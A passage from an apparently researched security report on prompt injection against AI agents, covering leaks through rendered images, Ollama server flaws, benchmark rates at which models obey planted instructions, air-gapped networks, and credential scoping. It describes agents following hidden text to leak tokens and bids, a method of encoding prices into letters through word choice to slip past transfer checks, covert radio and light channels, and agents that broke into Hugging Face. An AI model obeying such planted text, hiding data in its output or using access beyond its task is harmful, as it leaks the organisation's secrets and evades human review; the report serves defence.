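The same fault occurs when a provider runs the model. Rapid7, a security company, describes a 2026 flaw in OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac. The app automatically fetched images from the model's answers, which could have leaked access keys and source code. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Willison (2024) had already written that, as a general rule, a chat program has an exfiltration flaw if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images. He listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and others as earlier examples.

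The fixes belong in the program that displays the answers. It can show them as plain text, which is the most reliable option but loses tables and links. It can also remove HTML and images, or load images only from approved domains, as GitHub's Copilot Chat did in 2024. A content security policy makes the browser refuse outside requests even if dangerous HTML gets through. The policy has separate settings for images, embedded pages and forms, and its general default does not cover forms. If a developer restricts only images, a fake login form can still send out a password.

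| Repair | Images in the answer | Outside HTML elements | Search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text display | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Removing images and HTML from the answer | Closed, if the filter recognises every form | Closed, if the filter recognises every form | Open |
| Content security policy | Closed, except for permitted hosts | Closed, except for permitted hosts | Open |
| Egress rule on the machine that runs the tools | Closed only if the answer appears on that machine | Closed only if the answer appears on that machine | Closed |

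The first three repairs don't affect tools that make their own requests, so an organisation needs the egress rule as well as one of those repairs. The three repairs also leave ordinary links in place, and these leak data when someone clicks them.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Ollama's developers on 18 December 2025, followed up four times without an answer, and then published them, so users could not count on a quick fix. But a company that hosts its own model can usually choose a different display program and set the policy itself, while a customer of a finished chat product has to wait for the vendor.

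### Twenty flaws and their locations

PromptArmor argues that the fault in such attacks lies in the software around the model. It supports this with a list of 20 flaws in AI products, which names the faulty component in each case and traces none of the flaws to where the model was hosted. Several cases had more than one faulty component, so the numbers below add up to more than 20.

| Faulty component | Cases | Example |
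|---|---|---|
| Human approval step | 10 | Microsoft's agent could send e-mail and Teams messages without an adequate check |
| Display of the model's output | 9 | Images in answers leaked e-mails from a Superhuman inbox |
| Other tools that run code, control a browser or fetch content | 4 | A Snowflake agent had a tool that ran code outside its sandbox |
| Tool that opens web addresses | 3 | Atlassian's Rovo opened addresses that the model had composed |
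| Sandbox network controls | 2 | Claude Cowork accepted the attacker's key |

The zero for hosting is weaker evidence than it seems. PromptArmor's researchers look for ways to steer an application with planted text, so their collection would not include a breach of a provider's stored prompts. Nearly all the products in the collection are cloud services, and Ollama is the only one built for running models locally. PromptArmor also sells AI monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe that a local model is not enough.

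The argument doesn't depend on the count, however. In all nine display cases, the harmful request is sent after the model has finished writing, and a program that fetches an image works the same way whichever machine produced the text. Cowork comes closest to an exception. Its proxy failed to check keys, which PromptArmor reasonably classes as a sandbox fault, but the proxy had to allow Anthropic's address only because Anthropic hosted the model.

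### The software that the company now maintains

PromptArmor points out that a company running its own model, unlike a provider's customers, has to secure the program that loads the model and answers requests. It lists malware in model files and attacks that overload the server among the risks. Flaws that researchers found in Ollama in 2025 and 2026 illustrate the work involved.

The most serious flaw, known as Bleeding Llama, let attackers read an Ollama server's working memory. Threatroad's *Bleeding Llama* reports that this memory can include access keys, standing instructions, users' conversations and the output of connected tools. The flaw therefore exposed the prompts that companies run models in-house to protect. The security company Cyera estimated that over 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the public internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine,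 but teams that want to share a server have to change this setting, and many set it to accept connections from anywhere.

Default-deny egress does little against this kind of attack because the attacker connects to the server, and the stolen memory can leave in the server's reply, which firewalls normally allow. The company needs the patch and an inbound rule that admits only the machines that use the model. Ollama's list of changes for the patched version did not mention the security fix, so an administrator who used that list to decide which updates were urgent would not have known that this one was.

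Attackers can also get in through model files. VPNCentral's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* covers a flaw in the component that compresses models to save memory. Anyone able to upload a specially made model file could use it to read the server's memory, and no patch was listed when the flaw became public on 22 April 2026. The recommended precautions were to accept model files only from trusted sources and to keep strangers from using the upload function. A malware scan may also miss a model whose parameters someone has sabotaged, as in the scenario that *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* examines, because the file may contain no hostile code.

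A model server that accepts connections only from its own machine can still be attacked through the user's browser, which runs on that machine. In July 2025, Chris Moberly of GitLab found that a malicious website could attack Ollama's desktop app this way. According to *Ollama bug allows drive-by attacks*, the site could read the user's local chats and replace the model with a poisoned one. Ollama fixed the fault within hours.

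Ollama's record on updates is worse. Its Windows app regularly checks for updates in the background and installs them the next time it starts. Researchers at the security firm Striga found that the app did not verify an update's signature, which would prove who made it, and that a crafted update could place files outside the intended folder. Together, these faults let an attacker install code that keeps running after a restart. The Hacker News (2026) reported that both were still unpatched more than 90 days after Striga disclosed them to Ollama on 27 January. The update check also makes an outbound connection, even though people choose Ollama because it runs locally.

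All these cases concern one program, which researchers probably examine closely because so many people use it. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how other serving software compares. They do show that moving the prompts in-house reduces exposure only if the company restricts and patches its server about as well as the provider did, which is hard to do when the provider is large and has a full-time security team.

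### Resistance to planted instructions

Changing the model also changes how likely the agent is to follow the supplier's paragraph. Rahman and Kim tested whether a web page could make an agent send out a session token, and their experiment included four small open-weight models that ran locally. The table gives the share of attempts that leaked the token, first for ten types of plainly worded attack and then for a set of attacks that presented the leak as routine data handling.

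| Model | Plainly worded | Presented as routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o on plain attacks, but Qwen scored the same as GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller model, which suggests that size and training matter more than whether the weights are public. Mistral hardly changed between the two columns, which Rahman and Kim treat as an unexplained anomaly. They also ran one GPT-4o configuration twice and got 31.9% and then 40.0%, so small gaps in the table mean little.

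All six models are old, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested newer ones. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. In simulations, these agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

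The gap had narrowed by the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests in a simulated office, with attacks in e-mails, calendar events and documents. CAISI took 31 published attacks and used whichever worked best on each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran software that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the malicious text, so it is weak evidence about the size of the remaining gap.

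GLM-5.2 did much worse in other measurements. In July 2026, the security company F5 scored it 46.58 on an index where higher is safer, compared with 81.13 for Qwen3.5, another Chinese open-weight model, and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The F5 index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, so it is a poorer guide than CAISI's test to the risk of a third party stealing data.

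PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, is closer to the purchasing example because its agents carry out long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 39.0% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 31.4% against Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The rate was far lower for the best closed models, at 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. But among other closed models, it was 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, within the margin of error of both open-weight models, and 91.4% for Grok 4.5, the highest of all.

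In December 2026, Gray Swan released a public tracker with a similar range of results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company that replaces one of the most resistant closed models with an open-weight one should therefore expect many more successful injections. A company that replaces a less resistant closed model may see no increase.

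In these comparisons, CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any, because a company that downloads an open-weight model gets none. This is the right comparison for a buyer, but part of the difference may come from filters that a company could add itself rather than from the weights.

Rahman and Kim's test of ChatGPT points the same way. Their pages made GPT-4o leak the token in up to 100% of attempts when they called the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. They list five possible reasons and don't choose between them:

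- ChatGPT may have been running a different model.
- Its browsing tool may clean up pages before the model reads them.
- A separate classifier may detect injections.
- Its standing instructions may be stricter.
- The trials looked for leaks only in ChatGPT's replies, which may be the easiest place to filter.

On one page, ChatGPT did refuse openly, saying that the page contained only a placeholder. Rahman and Kim take this as a sign that something was checking the input. Whatever the cause, a company that builds an agent on a model alone starts without ChatGPT's protection, whether it uses OpenAI's API or its own servers.

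Published weights also help attackers prepare. Every attempt against a hosted model risks detection, but an attacker who knows that the manufacturer uses GLM-5.2 can download the model and practise for as long as they like without sending the company anything. An attacker who doesn't know which model the company uses may still succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

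### Adding filters and fixing the version

A company that runs its own model can build some of the protection that a provider would otherwise supply. Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 pages that presented the leak as routine and none of the clean pages. The same model, acting as the agent, had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials with such pages. Rahman and Kim call the 100% detection rate an upper bound because the detector's prompt described the attacks in advance. A company that wants to keep everything in-house would also have to use a local model as the detector, which Rahman and Kim did not test.

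Better standing instructions helped GPT-4o, but the effect depended on the exact wording. When the instructions listed the forbidden actions and banned sending the token "in any form", the leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they kept the list but omitted "in any form", the rate was 48.8%.

Open weights also let a company train the model further. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports that training taught one of Nvidia's open models to ignore 93% of planted instructions designed to waste computing time, up from 47%, with no loss of ability. Training against one kind of attack may not protect against another, such as data theft. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a version of Llama that researchers had trained to resist injection. It ignored a standard injection in all 20 trials, while ordinary Llama obeyed every time. But when the page presented the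 leak as routine, SecAlign still leaked the token in 32.5% of trials, no better than ordinary Llama.

A more dependable benefit is that a downloaded model stays the same until the company replaces it, so security test results remain valid. Customers of a hosted model have less assurance of this because the provider may pass some of their requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. However, keeping one version for a long time also preserves its weaknesses and gives attackers longer to find them.

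The local model's weaker resistance to injection matters less as the company closes more of the routes by which data can leave. If p is the chance that the model follows a planted instruction and q is the chance that a route out is then open, the expected number of leaks from N poisoned documents is N × p × q. Taking the FrontierBreach rates as a rough value for p, 1,000 poisoned documents would cause 24 leaks with Gemini 4 Carbon and 390 with GLM-5.2 if every route were open. GLM-5.2 would match Gemini's 24 only if q fell to about 0.06 (0.024 / 0.39). Switching to the local model would therefore reduce leaks from injection only if it helped the company block more than about 94% of the leaks that GLM-5.2 would otherwise cause.

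A company that runs the model itself can close every exit for stolen data if the task works with an empty allowlist and a plain-text display. With a hosted model, it can close nearly all the same exits. Only the provider's address stays open, and the company can restrict that with a key check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork. The benchmark also counts ransomware and tampering as successes, and closing exits prevents neither. Prompt injection alone is therefore a weak reason to move the model in-house. The stronger reason is to keep a provider from holding the company's prompts.

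### A provider's model over a private connection

Companies that want a leading closed model without sending prompts across the internet can use a cloud service such as AWS Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers. Customers connect from their private networks over the cloud provider's own lines, so they can block all internet traffic from the agent and still use the model. A company can also rent cloud machines and run an open-weight model there, as CAISI did for its GLM-5.2 tests.

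| Arrangement | Who handles the prompts | What the model call needs | Who patches the serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's public service | The provider | Internet access | The provider |
| Provider's model over a private connection | The cloud company | A private link to the cloud | The cloud company |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The company, on the cloud company's hardware | A private link to the cloud | The company |
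| Open-weight model on the company's own hardware | The company | A connection inside the company network | The company |

With the private connection, specialists run the serving software, which PromptArmor counts as an advantage of cloud services over local models. But an outside provider still processes the prompts, so the contract has to specify how long the provider keeps them and who may read them.

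A private connection can also have the same flaw as Cowork. Because the model service is shared, planted text might supply the attacker's key. The prompt, including the bids, would then run under the attacker's account, and the attacker could read it if that account logs its requests. The customer should therefore attach a rule to the connection that admits only its own account. The employee's browser will still load the supplier's logo when it displays the answer, unless the display program prevents it.

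The additional exposure may be small for the manufacturer, because it already keeps its files in Amazon's storage service. A company that stores its bids only in its own building would be giving the cloud company data it didn't already have.

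## Air-gapped networks: what still gets in and out

If the manufacturer keeps its bids in its own building and runs its own model, it can also disconnect the network that holds the bids from all outside networks. A name lookup or image request from the assistant then cannot reach an outside server. But employees still have to bring the supplier's proposal in, and eventually they will want to send something out.

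### Air gaps, data diodes and cross-domain transfers

An air-gapped system has no network connection to less trusted networks. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), data can cross the gap only on removable media, such as discs and USB drives, or through equipment built to control the transfer. An employee who carries a USB drive from one side to the other bridges the gap while the drive is in use.

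A data diode is hardware that passes data in only one direction. In a common design, one side has a light source and no sensor, and the other has a sensor and no light source, so no software fault can reverse the flow. Most network connections need replies, so a server in front of the diode receives data over an ordinary connection and re-sends it using a protocol that doesn't need them. With a diode pointing inward, the manufacturer could import proposals without giving the assistant a way to send data back through it, but the diode would not check what the proposals contain.

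A cross-domain transfer moves files between networks with different levels of trust and checks them in the process. The equipment blocks all data except what a set policy allows. If files must travel both ways, designers commonly use two data diodes, one for each direction, with separate filters. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) against treating a cross-domain system as a single appliance that eliminates risk.

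### Language models on disconnected networks

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre, and in August 2025 it made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped edition (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Google Cloud says the US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret missions. Resellers offer it too, including Cirrascale, which announced a fully air-gapped Gemini service in April 2026 (StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*). An organisation with an air-gapped network therefore no longer has to use an open-weight model, although the Gemini version it can install may lag behind the newest hosted one.

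The largest known plans for AI on isolated networks are military. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). A July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), quotes the department's aims, which include combining data and supporting decisions in combat. NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which it designed for agents, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic's Claude was among the few models available in classified settings until a contract dispute with the department.

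A classified network isn't necessarily air-gapped in the strict sense. It can link many sites and exchange files with less secret networks through cross-domain equipment, so agents on it may read a lot of text from outside.

### Text that passes the transfer checks

Suppose the supplier's proposal arrives on a connected computer and an employee submits it for transfer. The equipment scans it for malware and may open it on an isolated machine to watch how it behaves. The proposal contains no code, so it passes. The equipment then takes the file apart and builds a clean copy without anything that breaks the rules of the file format. White text on a white page follows those rules, so it stays in the copy.

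The Australian Cyber Security Centre says file conversion is meant to change a file's bytes while keeping the information the business needs. This works against malware, which depends on exact bytes, but not against a prompt injection in the text, because the conversion preserves the text's meaning.

Turning each page into a picture would remove the white text if the model reads only the picture, but instructions in ordinary black type would survive. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* uses the example of a model that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A closed government network might well import CVs, and a sentence that steers the model can look like any other sentence in a CV. A reviewer checking for malware has little reason to stop it.

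Other imports can carry text to an agent as well:

- **Software updates** include documentation and code comments, which a programming agent reads. A valid signature proves who published the update, whatever its comments tell an agent to do.
- **Datasets** often have free-text fields, such as customers' complaints. If the agent searches a store of imported records, a planted entry may sit there for months before a question brings it up.
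- **Removable media** may hold files that nobody submitted for checking, and an agent with access to the whole drive will read those too.

An organisation's transfer checks could include a model that looks for planted instructions, as Rahman and Kim's detector did, but such a model may miss attacks that nobody has described to it.

Importing less free text is a more reliable control. Military systems exchange fixed-format messages, in which every field has a defined type and length. If a manufacturer imported only part numbers and prices, a supplier would have no room to write a paragraph of instructions to the AI assistant. The assistant could still compare bids but could no longer summarise proposals.

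### Documents that carry data out

Anything an AI assistant writes on an air-gapped network stays there until a person or an approved transfer takes it out, so a leak can happen long after the assistant followed planted instructions. For example, the assistant might read a proposal containing such instructions in March and put competitors' prices into a draft that an employee sends in April.

The obvious draft for carrying data out is a letter to an unsuccessful bidder. The supplier's hidden paragraph could tell the model to end every letter to the supplier with a reference number made from the winning price. If the price is 412,000, the letter ends with "Ref. 26-412-000", which looks like an ordinary reference number to the employee who signs it.

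The model can also hide data in the text itself. A single or double space after each word can encode one bit, so the five bids from the earlier example, at 150 bytes, need 150 × 8 = 1,200 gaps between words, or about three pages. Equipment that tidies the spacing destroys that message, but not one encoded in the choice of words. By choosing between "price" and "cost", or "however" and "but", at 20 agreed places in the letter, the model can encode any number below 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, enough for one bid.

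The Australian Cyber Security Centre says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in valid files. It concludes that equipment handling complex documents can only reduce how much data leaks, and that searching for forbidden words won't stop a deliberate attempt. It also considers people unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and says they do worse as documents get longer or more frequent. Organisations that install a writing assistant should expect longer documents and more of them.

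Controlling who receives an exported document helps more, for the same reason that checking the destination worked better than checking the content in the network tests. The supplier gains nothing from a letter that goes only to the manufacturer's head office. If suppliers must receive letters, an employee can write them without the assistant, or the assistant can fill in a fixed template with no free text.

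The model's output could also lead an employee to carry the data out, for example with a message that a file is damaged and that the supplier's support desk can repair it. People who defend air-gapped networks already worry about insiders. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, said that attackers were turning to insiders because his country's defence networks were air-gapped, according to the Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

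### Malware on USB drives

Spies were stealing data from air-gapped networks long before anyone ran language models on them. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware publicly known to target these networks. All were built for espionage and moved data on USB drives. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or files that run automatically when someone inserts the drive.

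In most cases, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer at the target, which then infected any drive that staff plugged into it. In a few cases, there was no connected computer, and all the evidence suggested an accomplice on site. Several operations ran for years before anyone exposed them. Air-gapped machines don't send reports to security companies, so ESET's count probably misses some attacks.

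Such attacks have continued. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* covers ESET's later finding that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen data from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025:

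1. A victim opens a malicious shortcut on a connected computer, which installs the malware.
2. When someone plugs in a USB drive, the malware hides the files on it and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names.
3. On the air-gapped computer, opening one of these shortcuts runs the malware there.
4. The malware collects files and system details and puts them in a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the recycle bin.
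5. When the drive returns to a connected computer, the attackers receive the data and can load new commands for the next trip.

These cases show that staff do carry infected drives back and forth, even in governments. None of the malware in them relied on a language model. An attacker who plants text would have an easier start, because the agent only has to read it, with no Windows flaw or click on a shortcut needed. About half of ESET's 17 were one-way, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to take. An agent can follow a plain-language instruction, such as "find the competing bids", and work out where they are. But it has only its own tools and permissions, so it can't hide a folder on a USB drive unless it can write to one.

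### Sound, light and radio

Electronic equipment gives off signals that reveal what it is doing. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument across the laboratory jumped each time a military cipher machine scrambled a letter. According to the Hindustan Times, the company's engineers then picked up signals from a working cipher centre about 80 feet away and recovered three quarters of its messages within hours.

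Researchers now use software to produce such signals on purpose. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) made a computer's memory emit radio signals that carried 1,000 bits per second. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reached 4,000 bits per second by blinking a hard drive's indicator light. *Fansmitter* (2016) used sound from computers without speakers, and *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver.

| Channel | 40-byte key | One megabyte |
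|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory, 1,000 bits per second | 0.32 seconds | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Hard drive light, 4,000 bits per second | 0.08 seconds | About 33 minutes |
| DNS tunnelling at ten lookups a minute, for comparison | One lookup | About 37 hours |

The obstacles are therefore getting hostile code onto the machine and having a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, rather than speed. *COVID-bit* (2022) describes transmission as the last step, after the attacker has breached the air gap, spread through the internal network and gathered the data. An agent that can run code might remove the first obstacle, since planted text could tell it to write the transmitting code. The supplier who sends a document containing that text still has no receiver in the building unless an employee's phone or watch is already infected. The most secret US government rooms restrict phones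 and shield against emissions for this reason.

ESET found no confirmed use of a physical channel in a real attack and advises organisations to deal with USB drives first. The evidence for the other routes also varies, particularly for language models.

| Step | With language models | With other software |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile material enters in a file | Demonstrated on connected systems; inference for air-gapped ones | Real attacks, on infected USB drives |
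| The program inside gathers data without live commands | Demonstrated on connected systems | Real attacks |
| Data leaves on a USB drive | Inference, and the agent must be able to write to the drive | Real attacks |
| Data leaves inside an approved document | Models have disguised secrets when planted text told them to; the rest is inference | A risk that the Australian Cyber Security Centre says equipment can't eliminate |
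| Data leaves by light, sound or radio | Inference, and the agent must be able to run code | Laboratory demonstrations |

### Attacking without feedback

An attacker on the internet can try an injection, watch what happens and change the wording. A malicious supplier to an air-gapped manufacturer can send a document but learns nothing about its effect unless the manufacturer replies. If the manufacturer transfers files once a week in each direction, a hundred rounds of trial and error would take nearly two years.

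Retries greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, as Gray Swan's tests of Claude models showed. An air gap lowers an outsider's success rate back towards the rate for a single attempt. Even if an injection works, the outsider gets the data only if an export happens to reach them with the data still in it.

Attackers can partly make up for what they lose by practising on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model or, if the manufacturer runs an air-gapped Gemini, on Google's public service. But practice doesn't reveal the assistant's standing instructions, the names of its tools or the template for letters to bidders. An insider could supply those. An outsider could also send many differently worded documents at once, though each one gives the manufacturer another chance to notice the attack.

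The air gap makes theft much harder for outsiders. It matters less to a state that can spend years on one target and recruit an insider, and such states are also the attackers most interested in classified networks.

### Slower patches

Software updates also have to cross the gap. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google notifies customers of each release, and those who don't pay Google to operate the system have to download the software themselves. If an organisation carries updates across once a month and patches appear at random times, a patch waits about 15 days on average and up to a month, plus the time needed for checking and testing.

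Slow patching does little harm for many flaws, because a stranger can't connect to an air-gapped model server to read its memory. It matters for flaws that a malicious file can trigger, or that someone already inside can exploit, who may want to sabotage the network rather than steal from it. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC connects its guidance to AI that helps attackers find weaknesses. If flaws are found faster, each week of delay leaves more of them unpatched.

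Isolation also slows recovery after a break-in. In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described Operation Highland, an intrusion that lasted nearly a decade inside one organisation's internal network. Most machines in the affected part had no internet access. SecurityBrief UK reports that responders could not download clean software for them, and had to match replacements to many versions of Linux and rehearse the repair in a laboratory. According to The Hacker News (2026), resetting passwords did little because the intruders had compromised the login system itself.

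More frequent updates would shorten the delay, but each USB drive that carries one could also bring in something harmful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists routine maintenance and patching as a way to compromise an air gap. An inward diode eases this conflict because it can deliver updates every day without giving the assistant a way out. The main delay is then the time needed for checks and testing.

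## Limiting the agent's credentials and data access

Network controls, even an air gap, only limit where the purchasing assistant can send data. Its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it presents to other systems) determine what it can read and change. An assistant that can open every tender can leak every tender through any network connection the company left open, or copy the figures into a letter that an employee then mails. If it can also write to the shared drive, it can alter or delete files without sending anything out.

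Credentials therefore determine how much data each leak can contain, whether the network is open or closed. They don't change the expected number of leaks, N × p × q, where N is the number of poisoned documents, p is the chance that the model obeys one, and q is the chance that a route out is open.

### Whose access the agent uses

The easiest arrangement is for the agent to use its user's login. An agent on an employee's computer does this by default, because programs run with the rights of the person who starts them. An assistant that only has to summarise one proposal may therefore be able to open hundreds of old tenders, because its user has worked in purchasing for ten years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes sharing a login this way as one of several old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents.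 Logs also record the assistant's actions under the employee's name, so an investigator can't tell which of them opened a file.

Giving the agent its own identity lets the logs distinguish its actions from the employee's, and an administrator can then disable the agent without locking out the employee. But if one agent serves a whole department, its identity needs access to everything anyone in the department might ask about. An employee with no right to see a tender could then get it by asking the agent. This is a confused deputy problem that requires no planted text. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it.

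The third arrangement gives the agent a new token for each task. A token is a piece of data that a system accepts as proof of permission, usually for a limited time. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both the user and the agent. Suppose the user's rights are U, the agent's own rights are A, and the task needs T. A system that checks all three allows only

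U ∩ A ∩ T,

which means the actions that appear in all three sets. An employee may be able to read and edit every tender, and the assistant may have the right to read tenders but not edit them. If the task concerns tender 14, the token allows the assistant to read tender 14 and nothing else.

| Arrangement | What planted text can reach | Name in the log | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
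| User's login | Everything the user can open | The user | Change the user's login |
| Agent's own identity | Everything the agent can open for anyone | The agent | Disable the agent's account |
| Token for each task | What the task needs, until the token expires | Both | Revoke the token |

CoSAI illustrates the third arrangement with an agent that processes invoices. The agent has separate short-lived credentials for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and making small payments. A sample rule permits a payment only if the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. Under this rule, planted text can't make the agent pay an unapproved supplier, but it might make the agent pay an approved one 4,900 that the company doesn't owe. The rule limits each payment but not the total, so ten such payments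 would cost 49,000 unless the monitoring that CoSAI also recommends detects the pattern.

CoSAI says that when one agent gives part of its work to another, the rights should narrow at each step and must never exceed those of the person who started the task. Otherwise an agent that only has to convert a currency could inherit the right to pay invoices.

### Issuing a token for one task

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes how to build this in Amazon's cloud:

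1. An administrator creates a role for the agent, which is a set of permissions, and sets a ceiling that the role can't exceed even if somebody later edits it.
2. When a task starts, the company's software requests temporary credentials for that role and attaches a session policy, a list of the files and operations that this task needs. The policy can only narrow the role.
3. The credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes.
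4. Further conditions limit where the credentials work, for example only from the company's private network.

The fourth step matters because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the supplier obtained one, the condition would stop them from using it on their own computer. NIST recommends another protection, which makes a copied token useless unless the sender can also prove possession of a private key.

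The software that requests the credentials should choose the scope from the employee's request, before the agent reads any outside text. If the model chooses the scope after it has read the supplier's proposal, the hidden paragraph could lead it to request access to the whole drive.

AWS advises companies to base an agent's permissions on logs of what it has used. It also warns against granting more access whenever an agent reports an error. Planted text can cause these errors too, so an administrator who responds to each one by widening the agent's role may be granting the attacker's request.

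### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent can read it. NVIDIA's red team found tokens in code repositories, command histories, the configuration files where command-line tools store logins, and environment variables, which are settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs. Developers often put secrets in environment variables to avoid writing them to disk. This is reasonable if only the company's own code runs on the machine, but an agent with command-line access can print every variable with a single command.

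The red team's thefts through the chat window worked even when outbound connections were blocked, but they relied on secrets that the agents could read in this way. The team often claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and the agents regularly complied. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived secrets in a dedicated store and loading each one only into the memory of the process that needs it.

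A secret-adding proxy does this for web requests:

1. The sandbox contains a placeholder instead of the real key.
2. The agent's command sends a request that includes the placeholder.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the request is going to the service the key belongs to.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply back.

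CoSAI (2026) lists such a proxy among its recommended controls for agents. If someone persuades the agent to reveal its key, it can reveal only the placeholder. The flaw in Docker's proxy was in the third step, which is essential.

The agent can still use a key that it can't read. While the session lasts, planted text can make the agent send any request that the proxy allows, including one that deletes files if the key permits it. The key can also come back in a reply, for example if the service has a test page that repeats whatever it receives, so the proxy should also remove the key from replies.

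Cloud machines have another source of credentials, the metadata service. Any program on the machine can send a request to its fixed address, 169.254.169.254, and receive temporary credentials for the machine's own role. The request doesn't cross the internet, so a firewall at the edge of the network won't block it. An agent with a token for one folder might therefore obtain credentials for a role that can open every folder. BeyondTrust reports that Sonrai, another security company, had extracted credentials this way from AgentCore's Code Interpreter. CoSAI recommends blocking the sandbox's access to the address. Giving the machine's role few permissions limits the damage if the block fails.

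The last technique is revocation, which cancels a credential before it expires. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so a cancelled token may keep working. CoSAI suggests token lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegated work, and a central service that notifies every system when to stop accepting a token. Cancelling an agent's token should also cancel any token the agent passed to a helper.

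OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. According to CoSAI, an unchanging database password and a reusable key to the company's private network increased the damage.

### Claude Cowork's session token

Claude Cowork combines several of these techniques. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine that runs the agent's code. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for the current session only. Revoking this token doesn't affect the user's login. Cowork's proxy now also checks for this token in each request to Anthropic.

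Anthropic also lets users choose which folders Cowork's virtual machine can open and make each one read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software has to follow shortcuts before it checks whether a file is inside a permitted folder, because a shortcut there can point to a file outside it.

An agent that has followed planted instructions can still read everything in the selected folder, and can damage the files if the folder is writable. Each connector the user adds, such as one to an e-mail account, gives the agent access to more data. The session token and the folder setting protect the user's other files and logins from a compromised agent, but not the files the user asked it to work on.

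### A starter role that opened the whole account

Default settings can easily undo this work, and AWS's AgentCore is an example. According to BeyondTrust, the starter toolkit's default role could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in AWS Secrets Manager. An attacker who planted instructions in a spreadsheet could therefore have reached unrelated data and sent it out through name lookups until AWS closed that route.

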